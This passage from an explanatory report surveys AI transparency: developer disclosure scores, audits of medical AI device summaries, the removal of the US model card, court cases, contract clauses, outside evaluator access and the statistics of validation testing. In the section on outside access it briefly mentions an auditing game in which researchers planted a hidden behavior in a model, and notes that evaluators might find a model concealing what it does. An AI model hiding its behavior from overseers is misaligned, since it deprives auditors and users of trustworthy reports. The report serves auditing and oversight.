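Only nine of the indicators are the same as in 2024. Another 55 are new, and the team adapted the remaining 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

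Another reason for Mistral's fall is that it wrote its own report for the Index in 2024 but not in 2025. Some facts, such as how a company organizes its staff, are unlikely to be public unless the company supplies them for the Index. Mistral also went from a model with downloadable weights to one without.

Individual answers show clearer signs of decline. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and no longer listed the kinds of behavior its model should avoid. These cases don't show how common such losses of information are, because Wan and colleagues picked them as examples.

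There is no 2026 edition, so these are still the latest scores. They apply to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced.

### What developers withhold

The table gives the average share of indicators that the 13 developers satisfied in selected areas.

| Area | Average |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subject matter of the training data | 15% |
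| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water used in training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the developer obtained its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release, including terms of use and updates | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Protections for products built on the model | 75% |

Developers are most open about the rules their customers must follow and least open about what went into the model and what happened after its release.

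Some of the missing facts matter little to a hospital or law firm, but others affect whether it can trust a published test score. Twelve of the 13 developers published results on their models' capabilities, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. If a medical exam's questions were in a model's training data, a high score on that exam may partly reflect memorization. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests.

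Only four developers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Six had no public policy on how they number and retire model versions. A hospital whose letter-drafting tool depends on one of those six developers' models will find it harder to know when to repeat its own tests.

Developers give several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic called the information proprietary, using the same sentence for 27 indicators. Google argued that details of its training data could help people poison that data, and that figures on computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Wan and colleagues add that developers facing copyright lawsuits have a reason not to disclose information about their training data.

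IBM satisfied every indicator on data, computing power and other inputs, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much a company chooses to prioritize it. But that choice may be easier for IBM, which put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million. Writer, the only other developer to publish a cost, reported $7–8 million. Developers disclosed the least about training compute for the models that used the most, according to outside estimates, and those companies may have more to lose from disclosure.

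### Why companies that sell to businesses score higher

The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 22.5 for the two that sell mainly to consumers and 30 for those that sell to both. The gap is widest for data and computing power, where the business-focused developers earned about five times as many points as the others.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask developers for more information than consumers do. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask whether the developer trained it on pirated books. Someone generating pictures at home has much less use for the answer. IBM advertises the trustworthiness of its models to business customers.

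This is plausible, but the sample is only four companies, and all four wrote their own reports. Developers that wrote their own averaged 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports the Index team prepared. A fairer comparison is with Google, OpenAI and Meta, which also wrote their own reports and averaged 36. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are still far ahead of that, but Amazon is not. One company that declined to take part even argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

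A developer can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. The company Writer satisfied every indicator on usage data, although no developer published detailed figures on how much people use its model. Writer and IBM explained that they lack this information because their customers run the models.

### Summaries of FDA-cleared devices

The FDA publishes a summary of each medical device it clears, like the one for Bayesian Health's sepsis alert. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, collected 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and looked for evidence on six principles:

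- fairness, such as results for different groups of patients
- universality, such as tests at several hospitals
- traceability, such as records of data and model versions
- usability, such as tests with clinicians
- robustness, such as performance on noisy or incomplete data
- explainability, such as highlighted regions of an image

The researchers report that, of the 519 summaries they included, 24.7% had no evidence on any principle and none had evidence on all six. The median summary covered one. These figures understate the problem because they had already excluded another 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence. If those are counted, about 65% of the summaries had no evidence on any principle.

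Of the 519 summaries, 57.6% had evidence on robustness, the most common principle, and 3.5% had evidence on explainability, the rarest. The missing explanations may matter least, since most of those disclosed were heatmaps or similar visualizations, which have rarely improved diagnosis in experiments. The decline in evidence on usability is more worrying, because this is where a hospital would look for tests of how clinicians respond to the device. The share of summaries with such evidence fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025, while the share with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%.

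Other audits looked for more basic facts. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices that the agency authorized in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without a condition whom the device classifies correctly). The trade organization RAPS (2025) reported on a study of 903 devices, for which these figures were also typically unavailable.

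Information about the patients is scarcer still. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an audit of 691 devices, found a sample size for 46.7% of them and demographic information for 4.5%. In the 2024 group, 15.5% of summaries gave race or ethnicity. Bayesian Health's summary is unusually informative by these standards.

Salih and colleagues point out that evidence may exist without being public, so a gap in a summary does not prove that the company skipped a test. A hospital can ask the vendor for the evidence, but a patient or an outside researcher has little chance of getting it.

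### European radiology software

European auditors have less published information to examine. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that EU device rules require a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and for Class III devices, the highest-risk class. Most AI products are in neither group.

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined the 14 radiology products on the European market in January 2023 that were certified in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. They answered 55 questions about each product using vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database, giving half a point for partial answers. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

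Four of the 14 products had no public performance results, and nine had no public information on where the training data came from. For ten, the vendor did not mention any demographic groups in which the product was untested or unsuitable. No vendor described how it monitored the product for bias.

The true figures may be somewhat better. The researchers spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, and a single researcher did the scoring. They also left out paywalled papers and papers without a company author, although a hospital might value an independent study more than the vendor's own.

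Vendors probably know much more than they publish. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, the developers of three medical AI tools answered an earlier version of the questionnaire, and the tools scored 67%, 67% and 59%, about twice the median for the 14 products. The comparison is rough because the tools and some of the questions differed, but the Transparency Index found a similar gap between reports that developers wrote and those they did not. The developers of the three tools listed business constraints and missing information about data from outside sources among the obstacles to saying more.

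Some older evidence shows the same problem. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues in which only 36 of 100 European-certified products had peer-reviewed evidence of their performance. Access to information has not improved much since. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, from 2026, notes that detailed information on what certified products do is still not public and the EU database still incomplete.

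These audits mostly cover software that analyzes images or measurements, but one from veterinary medicine also covers tools that write text. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (2026) gave commercial veterinary imaging tools an average score of 13.1%, weighted by clinical risk. Generative tools and "ambient" ones, which typically listen to a consultation and draft the notes, averaged 1.8%, and more than half of them scored zero. Only 2.1% of the vendors of these tools cited peer-reviewed evidence. Vendors in human medicine may publish more, but a hospital choosing a tool to draft discharge letters shouldn't assume that they do.

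### Objections to disclosure scores

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models, criticized the first edition of the Transparency Index in a blog post. Its main complaint was that the Index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, not how transparent the company is. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100, including half the available points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it was built. Releasing the weights and the training data, which many researchers consider the core of transparency, was worth 3 points.

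EleutherAI also predicted that companies would treat the score as a target and hire staff to write documents that satisfy the checklist but help nobody. The critics were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought the Index had scored unfairly, or belonged to institutions involved in it. Still, their objection to counting points is a good one, and the 2025 edition addresses it only in part. Its stricter indicators give less credit for vague statements, and a developer now has to publish code and prompts before a test counts as reproducible, but an organization chart still earns as many points as a risk evaluation.

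The prediction about targets has come partly true. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the examples they supplied. That is harmless if the content is good, and some of it clearly is, since IBM was the only developer to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. The Index also led companies to disclose previously unpublished information in their 2024 reports, on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

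Other answers earn a point without being much use to a buyer. Wan and colleagues quote one in which IBM lists risk scores, such as 0.87 for deception, and notes that high scores are good. A bank can't tell from this how often the model would mislead its customers. The scores are also for Granite 3.0, but the Index assessed the later Granite 3.3. Conversely, Wan and colleagues list it as a step backward that Meta stopped stating how many chips it trained on. For Llama 4, Meta instead published the type of chip and the total hours of use, and the hours are arguably a better guide to how much computing the model required.

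The scorers give a company a point for supplying information, and for most indicators they have no way to test whether that information is true. IBM is the only developer whose risk evaluation outsiders can repeat.

A high score doesn't make a model understandable either. IBM's model has 8 billion parameters, far too many for anyone to follow. A hospital that wants to examine a model's internals can do more with DeepSeek's model, which scored 32, than with Claude 4, which scored 46, because DeepSeek's weights can be downloaded. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 prominent open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

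Full disclosure does not show that a product is safe, since a company can describe a dangerous product in full, and a device with a thin public summary may have passed thorough tests. Even complete figures for sensitivity and specificity would not establish that patients do better when a hospital uses the device. The title of a 2026 review of FDA-authorized devices gives its main result: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

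The individual answers are more useful to a buyer than the total. A law firm could look up how long a developer keeps the text that users enter and how it handles old versions of its model, and ignore the indicators on water and organization charts. But the Index scores only the developer of the underlying model, so the firm would learn nothing from it about the company that built a contract-review product on that model.

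## Attempts to obtain more from vendors

A law firm that wants to know more about a contract-review product than the vendor has published can try to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to answer its questions. Regulators have also ordered vendors to disclose information, people affected by models have sued for it, and a few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. The evidence on these routes consists of individual cases, so it covers what someone obtained and on what terms, but not how often others would succeed.

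### The rise and removal of the US model card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies the software hospitals use to keep patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, according to a letter to HHS from the California Department of Justice (2026).

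In late 2023 ONC finalized the HTI-1 rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) says the rule contained the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supplied with it. These attributes formed a model card, which listed who built the tool and who funded it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how it had been validated, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the card up to date. The card was for users of the software, so outside researchers could not simply look it up.

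In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the model card as part of a plan to remove 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria. Its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still abolishes the card. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them current, or manage the risks of their predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so hospitals are entitled to the cards until then.

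ONC gave its reasons in its proposal in the Federal Register (2025). Vendors had told the agency that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the cards had led anyone to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It had estimated that the policy would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but now believed that such benefits were not appearing. Vendors also objected that the work was burdensome and held back innovation, and that other technology companies could sell similar AI without these duties. ONC conceded that it lacked the authority to treat everyone alike. There was also a political reason, since President Trump had revoked a 2023 executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review actions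 taken under it.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a healthcare blog, summarizes the reasons given in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety falls under the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination.

The first reason is plausible, since a nurse who has just seen a sepsis flag has no use for most of the 31 items. But ONC's source for the claim was a letter that the vendors' trade association wrote in April 2025, less than four months after the cards became available. The lack of public evidence is also weak support, because the cards are inside hospitals' software and ONC cited no attempt to measure their use.

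According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams might read a card once before the hospital buys the tool, and later use it to compare the vendor's promises with the results. Counting how often clinicians open the card during care would not capture either use.

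In August 2022 the California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about the commercial decision tools they used. Many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was unbiased, and they generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards were available, so it is evidence that hospitals lacked information, but not that the cards supplied it. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. That result does not show that they would read a model card. Neither California nor ONC gave an example of a card changing, or failing to change, a hospital committee's decision.

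ONC's estimate for sepsis was doubtful from the start because ONC assumed that hospitals with more information would use more sensitive models. But a hospital cannot learn from a model card which alert threshold it needs, and Wong and colleagues found that this threshold varied widely between sites. Still, one year was too short to test a ten-year estimate.

Other rules only partly cover the same ground. Many of the tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's device review, as Nonalgorithmic points out, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. That rule requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, but ONC will no longer require vendors to tell them whether a tool does. The California Department of Justice argues that identifying these tools becomes much harder without model cards.

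The projected savings of $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity, are for the whole rule, and there is no separate figure for the cards. California complained that the proposal had ignored the burden of removing the cards on healthcare providers, who may now each have to request the same facts from the same vendor.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that developers will have more time for their customers' needs and that competition will increase. Vendors can still provide model cards under the change. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, welcomed parts of the rule in a statement that does not mention the cards. WEDI, another industry group, had opposed changing the requirements for decision support. According to TechTarget, WEDI warned that developers might keep their existing features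 at first but remove them as products evolve. If WEDI is right, the effect on model cards will take several years to appear.

### What claimants obtained in court

A court can order a company to reveal information that it would never publish. The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had violated this right, but CK could not get the ruling enforced and went to a court in Vienna, which asked the EU Court of Justice what the right includes.

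The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested it might be sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

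The Court also ruled that a company cannot refuse to disclose information merely because it is a trade secret. The company must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access to trade secrets, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

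The judgment therefore gave CK a clearer right to an explanation, but not the explanation itself. The case went back to Vienna more than five years after the first Austrian ruling.

The Court's suggestion fits the mathematical results on explanations rather well, because a lender can answer such questions reliably by querying the model, but not by using SHAP values.

The right covers only decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects. A credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, but a sepsis flag that a nurse weighs against other signs probably would not. The right belongs to the person whose data the company processed, so a bank that buys scores cannot use it to learn how the vendor calculates them.

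Eric Loomis obtained less in the United States. He pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The vendor, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the tool weighed its inputs.

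In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge had other grounds for it and that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind his COMPAS score. Checking them let him correct a wrong input but not find a fault in the model. One justice wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

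The case did lead to some disclosure for others, which judges can use without knowing the COMPAS formula. The court required future reports containing COMPAS scores to include warnings that the method is secret, that scores describe groups, not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The reports must also mention studies that raised questions about the tool's treatment of minority offenders.

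Sometimes a lawsuit restricts the use of a model without revealing how it works. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over performance scores that a software company, SAS, calculated with a proprietary method. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

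Regulators can also use consumer law. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures when it advertises them. A hospital comparing tools that draft discharge letters would learn more from that explanation than from the figure.

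When a government deploys the AI, public-records law offers another way to obtain information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the records show four of the six vendors received compliance demands in the first three months, for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These figures measure how often human review changed the outcome, but not how the models work. The public normally couldn't obtain similar records from a private insurer.

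### What a contract can secure

Hospitals can seek information from vendors before a dispute arises. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 source attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. One guide to hospital AI governance, in its appendix *ONC HTI-1*, already requires them before a hospital accepts a clinical AI tool. The guide also says that vendors who withhold the documents are violating federal certification requirements. From 28 December, hospitals can still use the checklist, but they can no longer warn vendors that withholding the documents violates those requirements.

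Public buyers have published contract clauses that others can copy. The City of Amsterdam's standard clauses for algorithmic systems separate information about a system's purpose, data and design choices from its technical workings, such as source code. The city can examine the technical workings in an audit while keeping them confidential. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a network of public buyers updated in 2025, cover technical documentation, automatic logs, audits and help with explaining individual decisions. In a 2025 memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22), the White House asked US agencies to seek notice before vendors add AI features to products the agencies already use.

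Drawing on clauses like these, a hospital or bank could realistically ask for the following:

- **Intended use and exclusions.** The vendor should state what the tool is for and on whom it has not been tested. Vendors of reviewed medical devices have usually written much of this already.
- **Test results by subgroup.** The hospital needs the number of cases as well as the percentages, and the definition of a correct result.
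- **Version history and notice of updates.** Notice should arrive early enough for the hospital to repeat its tests, and should cover changes to the underlying foundation model and the vendor's hidden instructions.
- **Logs.** Each entry should record the input, the output, the time and the version, so that staff can reconstruct what a doctor saw.
- **The right to test locally.** This includes running altered records through the tool, and ideally sharing the results with other hospitals.
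- **Notice of incidents.** US vendors that handle patient data must already report data breaches to the hospital. A contract can extend this to serious errors that the vendor discovers at other customers' sites.

A vendor may be unable, rather than unwilling, to provide precise results for a subgroup of patients. Bayesian Health's test of its sepsis alert included 233 visits with sepsis, so a group that made up 5% of them would have about 12 cases. If the alert caught ten, its measured sensitivity would be 83%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 52% to 98%. A vendor can share this figure, but it would have to test more patients to make it precise.

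Vendors have stronger reasons to refuse requests for weights, source code and training records, because the weights and code are valuable to competitors and the records may belong to other hospitals' patients. The Amsterdam clauses allow an independent expert to examine this material in confidence. The expert can then answer some of the buyer's questions without giving the buyer a copy.

A software company that builds on someone else's foundation model may not have the information, because most developers publish little about their training data and a small company is unlikely to learn much more. It can honestly promise only to pass on what the developer discloses, including notice of a new version. Even that promise may be of little use if the developer has no clear policy on versions.

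A clause can also require more than a vendor can deliver. Under the EU model clauses, the supplier agrees to help identify the key factors behind an individual result and the changes to the input that would have led to a different one. The vendor of a credit model can supply such changes. But existing methods cannot reliably identify the key factors behind a discharge letter drafted by a model, so a vendor that accepts this clause may give a plausible explanation without knowing whether it reflects how the model produced the letter.

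Published clauses are evidence of what buyers want, but most signed contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how often vendors accept these clauses. A large hospital group has a better chance of getting them than a rural clinic, which may have to take the vendor's standard terms. The federal rule entitled both to the same card without negotiating.

### Levels of outside access

Outsiders need some access to the model to check a vendor's documents and contractual promises. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish between sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, examining or altering its internals, and seeing related information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. They argue that an audit limited to inputs and outputs can miss serious faults.

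Most deployers can get query access, which is enough to answer many of their questions, such as whether a higher income would have changed a decision. But a deployer cannot test every possible input, and may not notice if the vendor changes the model during the tests, unless the contract requires the vendor to disclose changes.

Access to a model's internals lets researchers use tools that read its activations, but training data may be more useful to an auditor. In Anthropic's auditing game, searching the first-stage training documents worked well without such tools, although researchers had planted the behavior through documents. Researchers used both these tools and training data to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian.

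Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but almost none of these models come with their training data. Getting access to a closed model's weights or training data usually requires working with the company, and two developers set out new terms for this in late 2026.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

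OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's, for six people | Agreed separately with each organization |
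| Redaction | Narrow redactions; no veto | Confidential information |
| Publication | METR reports its own findings | Independent, but OpenAI may request delays |

These terms provide much more than a questionnaire can, because evaluators inside a company can compare its statements with its records. But unlike bank examiners, whose authority comes from law, these evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they are examining. Readers also cannot judge a redaction without knowing what it removed. Delays may matter more than they seem, because developers replace their models so often that a late report could describe a version customers no longer use.

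A hospital benefits indirectly. These organizations specialize in the safety of the most capable models, and their reports might reveal that a developer's monitoring is poor or that a model conceals what it does. The organizations are unlikely to measure how often a model leaves a medication out of a discharge letter. The agreements also do not cover the software company that writes the instructions for the letter tool and sells it to the hospital.

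The table brings together the routes to each kind of information.

| Information | Who can get it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and main test results | Anyone, for many FDA-cleared devices; otherwise the buyer | Public summary; contract |
| The 31 source attributes of predictive tools | Users of certified US record software until 28 December 2026; after that, buyers whose vendors agree | Regulation, then contract |
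| Subgroup results, version history, logs and notices of updates or incidents | The deployer, if the vendor agrees and has the information | Contract |
| Performance on the deployer's own cases | The deployer | Local testing, with the vendor's permission where necessary |
| How one's own data led to an automated decision | The person affected, in the EU | Request to the company, then a regulator or court |
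| A secret formula or source code | A court or authority, and sometimes an independent expert | Litigation or a confidential audit |
| A public agency's records of how a vendor performed | Anyone, subject to exemptions | Public-records request or lawsuit |
| Weights and activations | Anyone, for open models; selected evaluators, for closed ones | Download; access agreement |
| Training data, internal test results and safety practices | Selected evaluators, within their agreed scope | Work inside the company |

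## What testing can and cannot prove

A hospital that can get neither a faithful explanation of a model nor its training data can still test the model on its own patients. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that a good test matters more than an explanation. Their argument is strong when the model stays the same and its mistakes are fairly common but, mostly for statistical reasons, weaker when mistakes are rare or vendors keep replacing the model.

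### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors accept such drugs because trials show that they work. If a trial can justify a drug with an unknown mechanism, it should also be able to justify an opaque model for the task it tested. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, calls this comparison with drugs the best objection to the view that doctors should avoid opaque models. London adds that plausible theories have often misled medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials proved them wrong. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because people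 can understand it will misdiagnose some patients unnecessarily.

The premises about drugs are hard to dispute, and most objections are to the last step, which assumes that a trial of a model proves as much as a trial of a drug. Grote (2023) replies in *The Allure of Simplicity* that drug results often carry over to ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, whereas a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. Poor lighting in a Thai hospital made many images unusable for one eye-screening model. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, whereas lithium is always the same substance.

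Grote also objects that good average performance may not make a model reliable for an individual patient. This is true, but it applies equally to lithium. Chan sees a difference, because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows the reasons for the decision and can hold back if people of the patient's age or ethnicity were rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, answer that a doctor can likewise compare the patient with the model's training data. But the doctor can do this only if the vendor has disclosed what kinds of patients the data came from, and few public summaries of FDA-cleared devices include this information. Disclosure therefore matters more when doctors rely on validation rather than explanations.

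Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend. They conclude that the arguments rule out opaque models that decide alone, but not those that advise a clinician. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (*Beyond Explainability*, 2025) extend the case for validation to finance and criminal justice. They want the law to require testing before and after deployment, and they warn that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy. They leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

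### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its tool for drafting discharge letters states a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 letter in 10,000. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent letters contain no such error is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough letters that a tool with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

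$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx 30{,}000$$

If the hospital finds an error, it needs to check more letters to support the same claim. The last column of the table gives the chance that a very good tool, with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, would pass.

| Errors allowed | Letters needed | Chance that the very good tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
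| 1 | 47,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The shortest test has about a one-in-four chance of rejecting a tool ten times better than required. The hospital also has to choose the test's length before it starts. If it plans for 30,000 letters and goes on to 47,000 only because it found an error, the chance of passing a tool with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Drug safety specialists use a shortcut for the first row, called the rule of three. After $n$ cases without an event, the upper limit for the event's rate is about $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk, and that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 600 of the 30,000 letters are for dialysis patients, the hospital has shown only that the rate for them is below 1 in 200.

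Measuring common errors takes far fewer cases than measuring rare, serious ones. Bayesian Health's sepsis alert missed about a fifth of cases, and a few hundred patients with sepsis are enough to measure that rate reasonably well. To support its advertised rate of less than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 by testing alone, Pieces Technologies would have needed about 300,000 representative summaries with no severe hallucinations.

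Someone also has to check the letters. At five minutes each, 30,000 letters take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only half of the dangerous doses, finding none in 30,000 letters supports a limit of 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. The same problem arises with self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that demonstrating their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths would take millions of miles of driving, and possibly billions.

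### Representative and independent cases

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble future ones. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the software engineering term "operational profile" for how often each kind of case occurs in a user's work. A tool's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of case, weighted by that profile, so two users of the same tool can have very different rates.

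Suppose the letter tool gets a dose wrong in 1 in 1,000 letters for patients who transferred from another hospital, and in 1 in 100,000 other letters. The overall error rate is then about 1 in 50,000 at a hospital where 1% of patients are transfers, and about 1 in 3,300 at one where 30% are. The second hospital would be wrong to rely on the first's test result, even if that result was excellent and honestly reported.

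A collection of difficult cases has the opposite problem. It is good for finding faults, but the number found is a poor guide to how often they will cause failures. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A vendor that reports how many problems its testers found and fixed has therefore not given a failure rate.

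The cases also have to be independent, and failures often cluster. Suppose the 30,000 letters come from 300 clinics, and the tool misreads doses only from clinics that record them in an unusual format, but misreads every dose from those clinics. The hospital then has 300 independent cases instead of 30,000, so a test with no errors only limits the chance of failure at the next clinic to 1 in 100.

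Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem for a nuclear plant's safety system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they report that the assumption is sometimes harmless, and that in some situations a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. A perfect record may mean that failures are rare, or that they come in clusters and the test has not reached one yet. A few isolated failures are evidence against clusters.

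A hospital can reduce the problem by spreading its test over many wards, doctors and months, and by counting clinics or patients instead of letters when it calculates confidence. Some of the problem will remain, because the hospital doesn't know in advance what the failures will have in common.

### What a new version does to the evidence

All of this evidence is about one version of the tool. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that, for self-driving cars, test results support a claim about reliability only if they come from the same version of the software, so each new version needs some testing on the road. A letter tool's version includes the language model, the vendor's hidden instructions and any library of guidelines. A hospital that discharges 30,000 patients a year would need a year's letters for the shortest test in the table, and the vendor may well have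 changed something by then.

Updates can change a model's behavior substantially. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models that grade essays, comparing an older and a newer version from the same model family in five cases. The newer version was measurably harsher or more lenient in all five. Agreement with human graders changed in four, though the researchers had expected it to stay about the same. One update to Anthropic's Sonnet model improved agreement slightly, and the next reduced it by a larger amount. The models ran on a hosting company's servers, so some of the changes may come from how the company ran them, but a customer would notice the same effect.

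Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a model update reopens only the evidence it affects. To find that evidence, a hospital with a sepsis model can run the new version on the old test records. If 95% of the flags are the same, the earlier checks still hold for those patients, and staff need to review only the other 5%. This comparison works badly for letters, because a new language model will probably word nearly all of them differently. Another language model could compare the doses in the old and new letters, but then the hospital has to validate that model as well.

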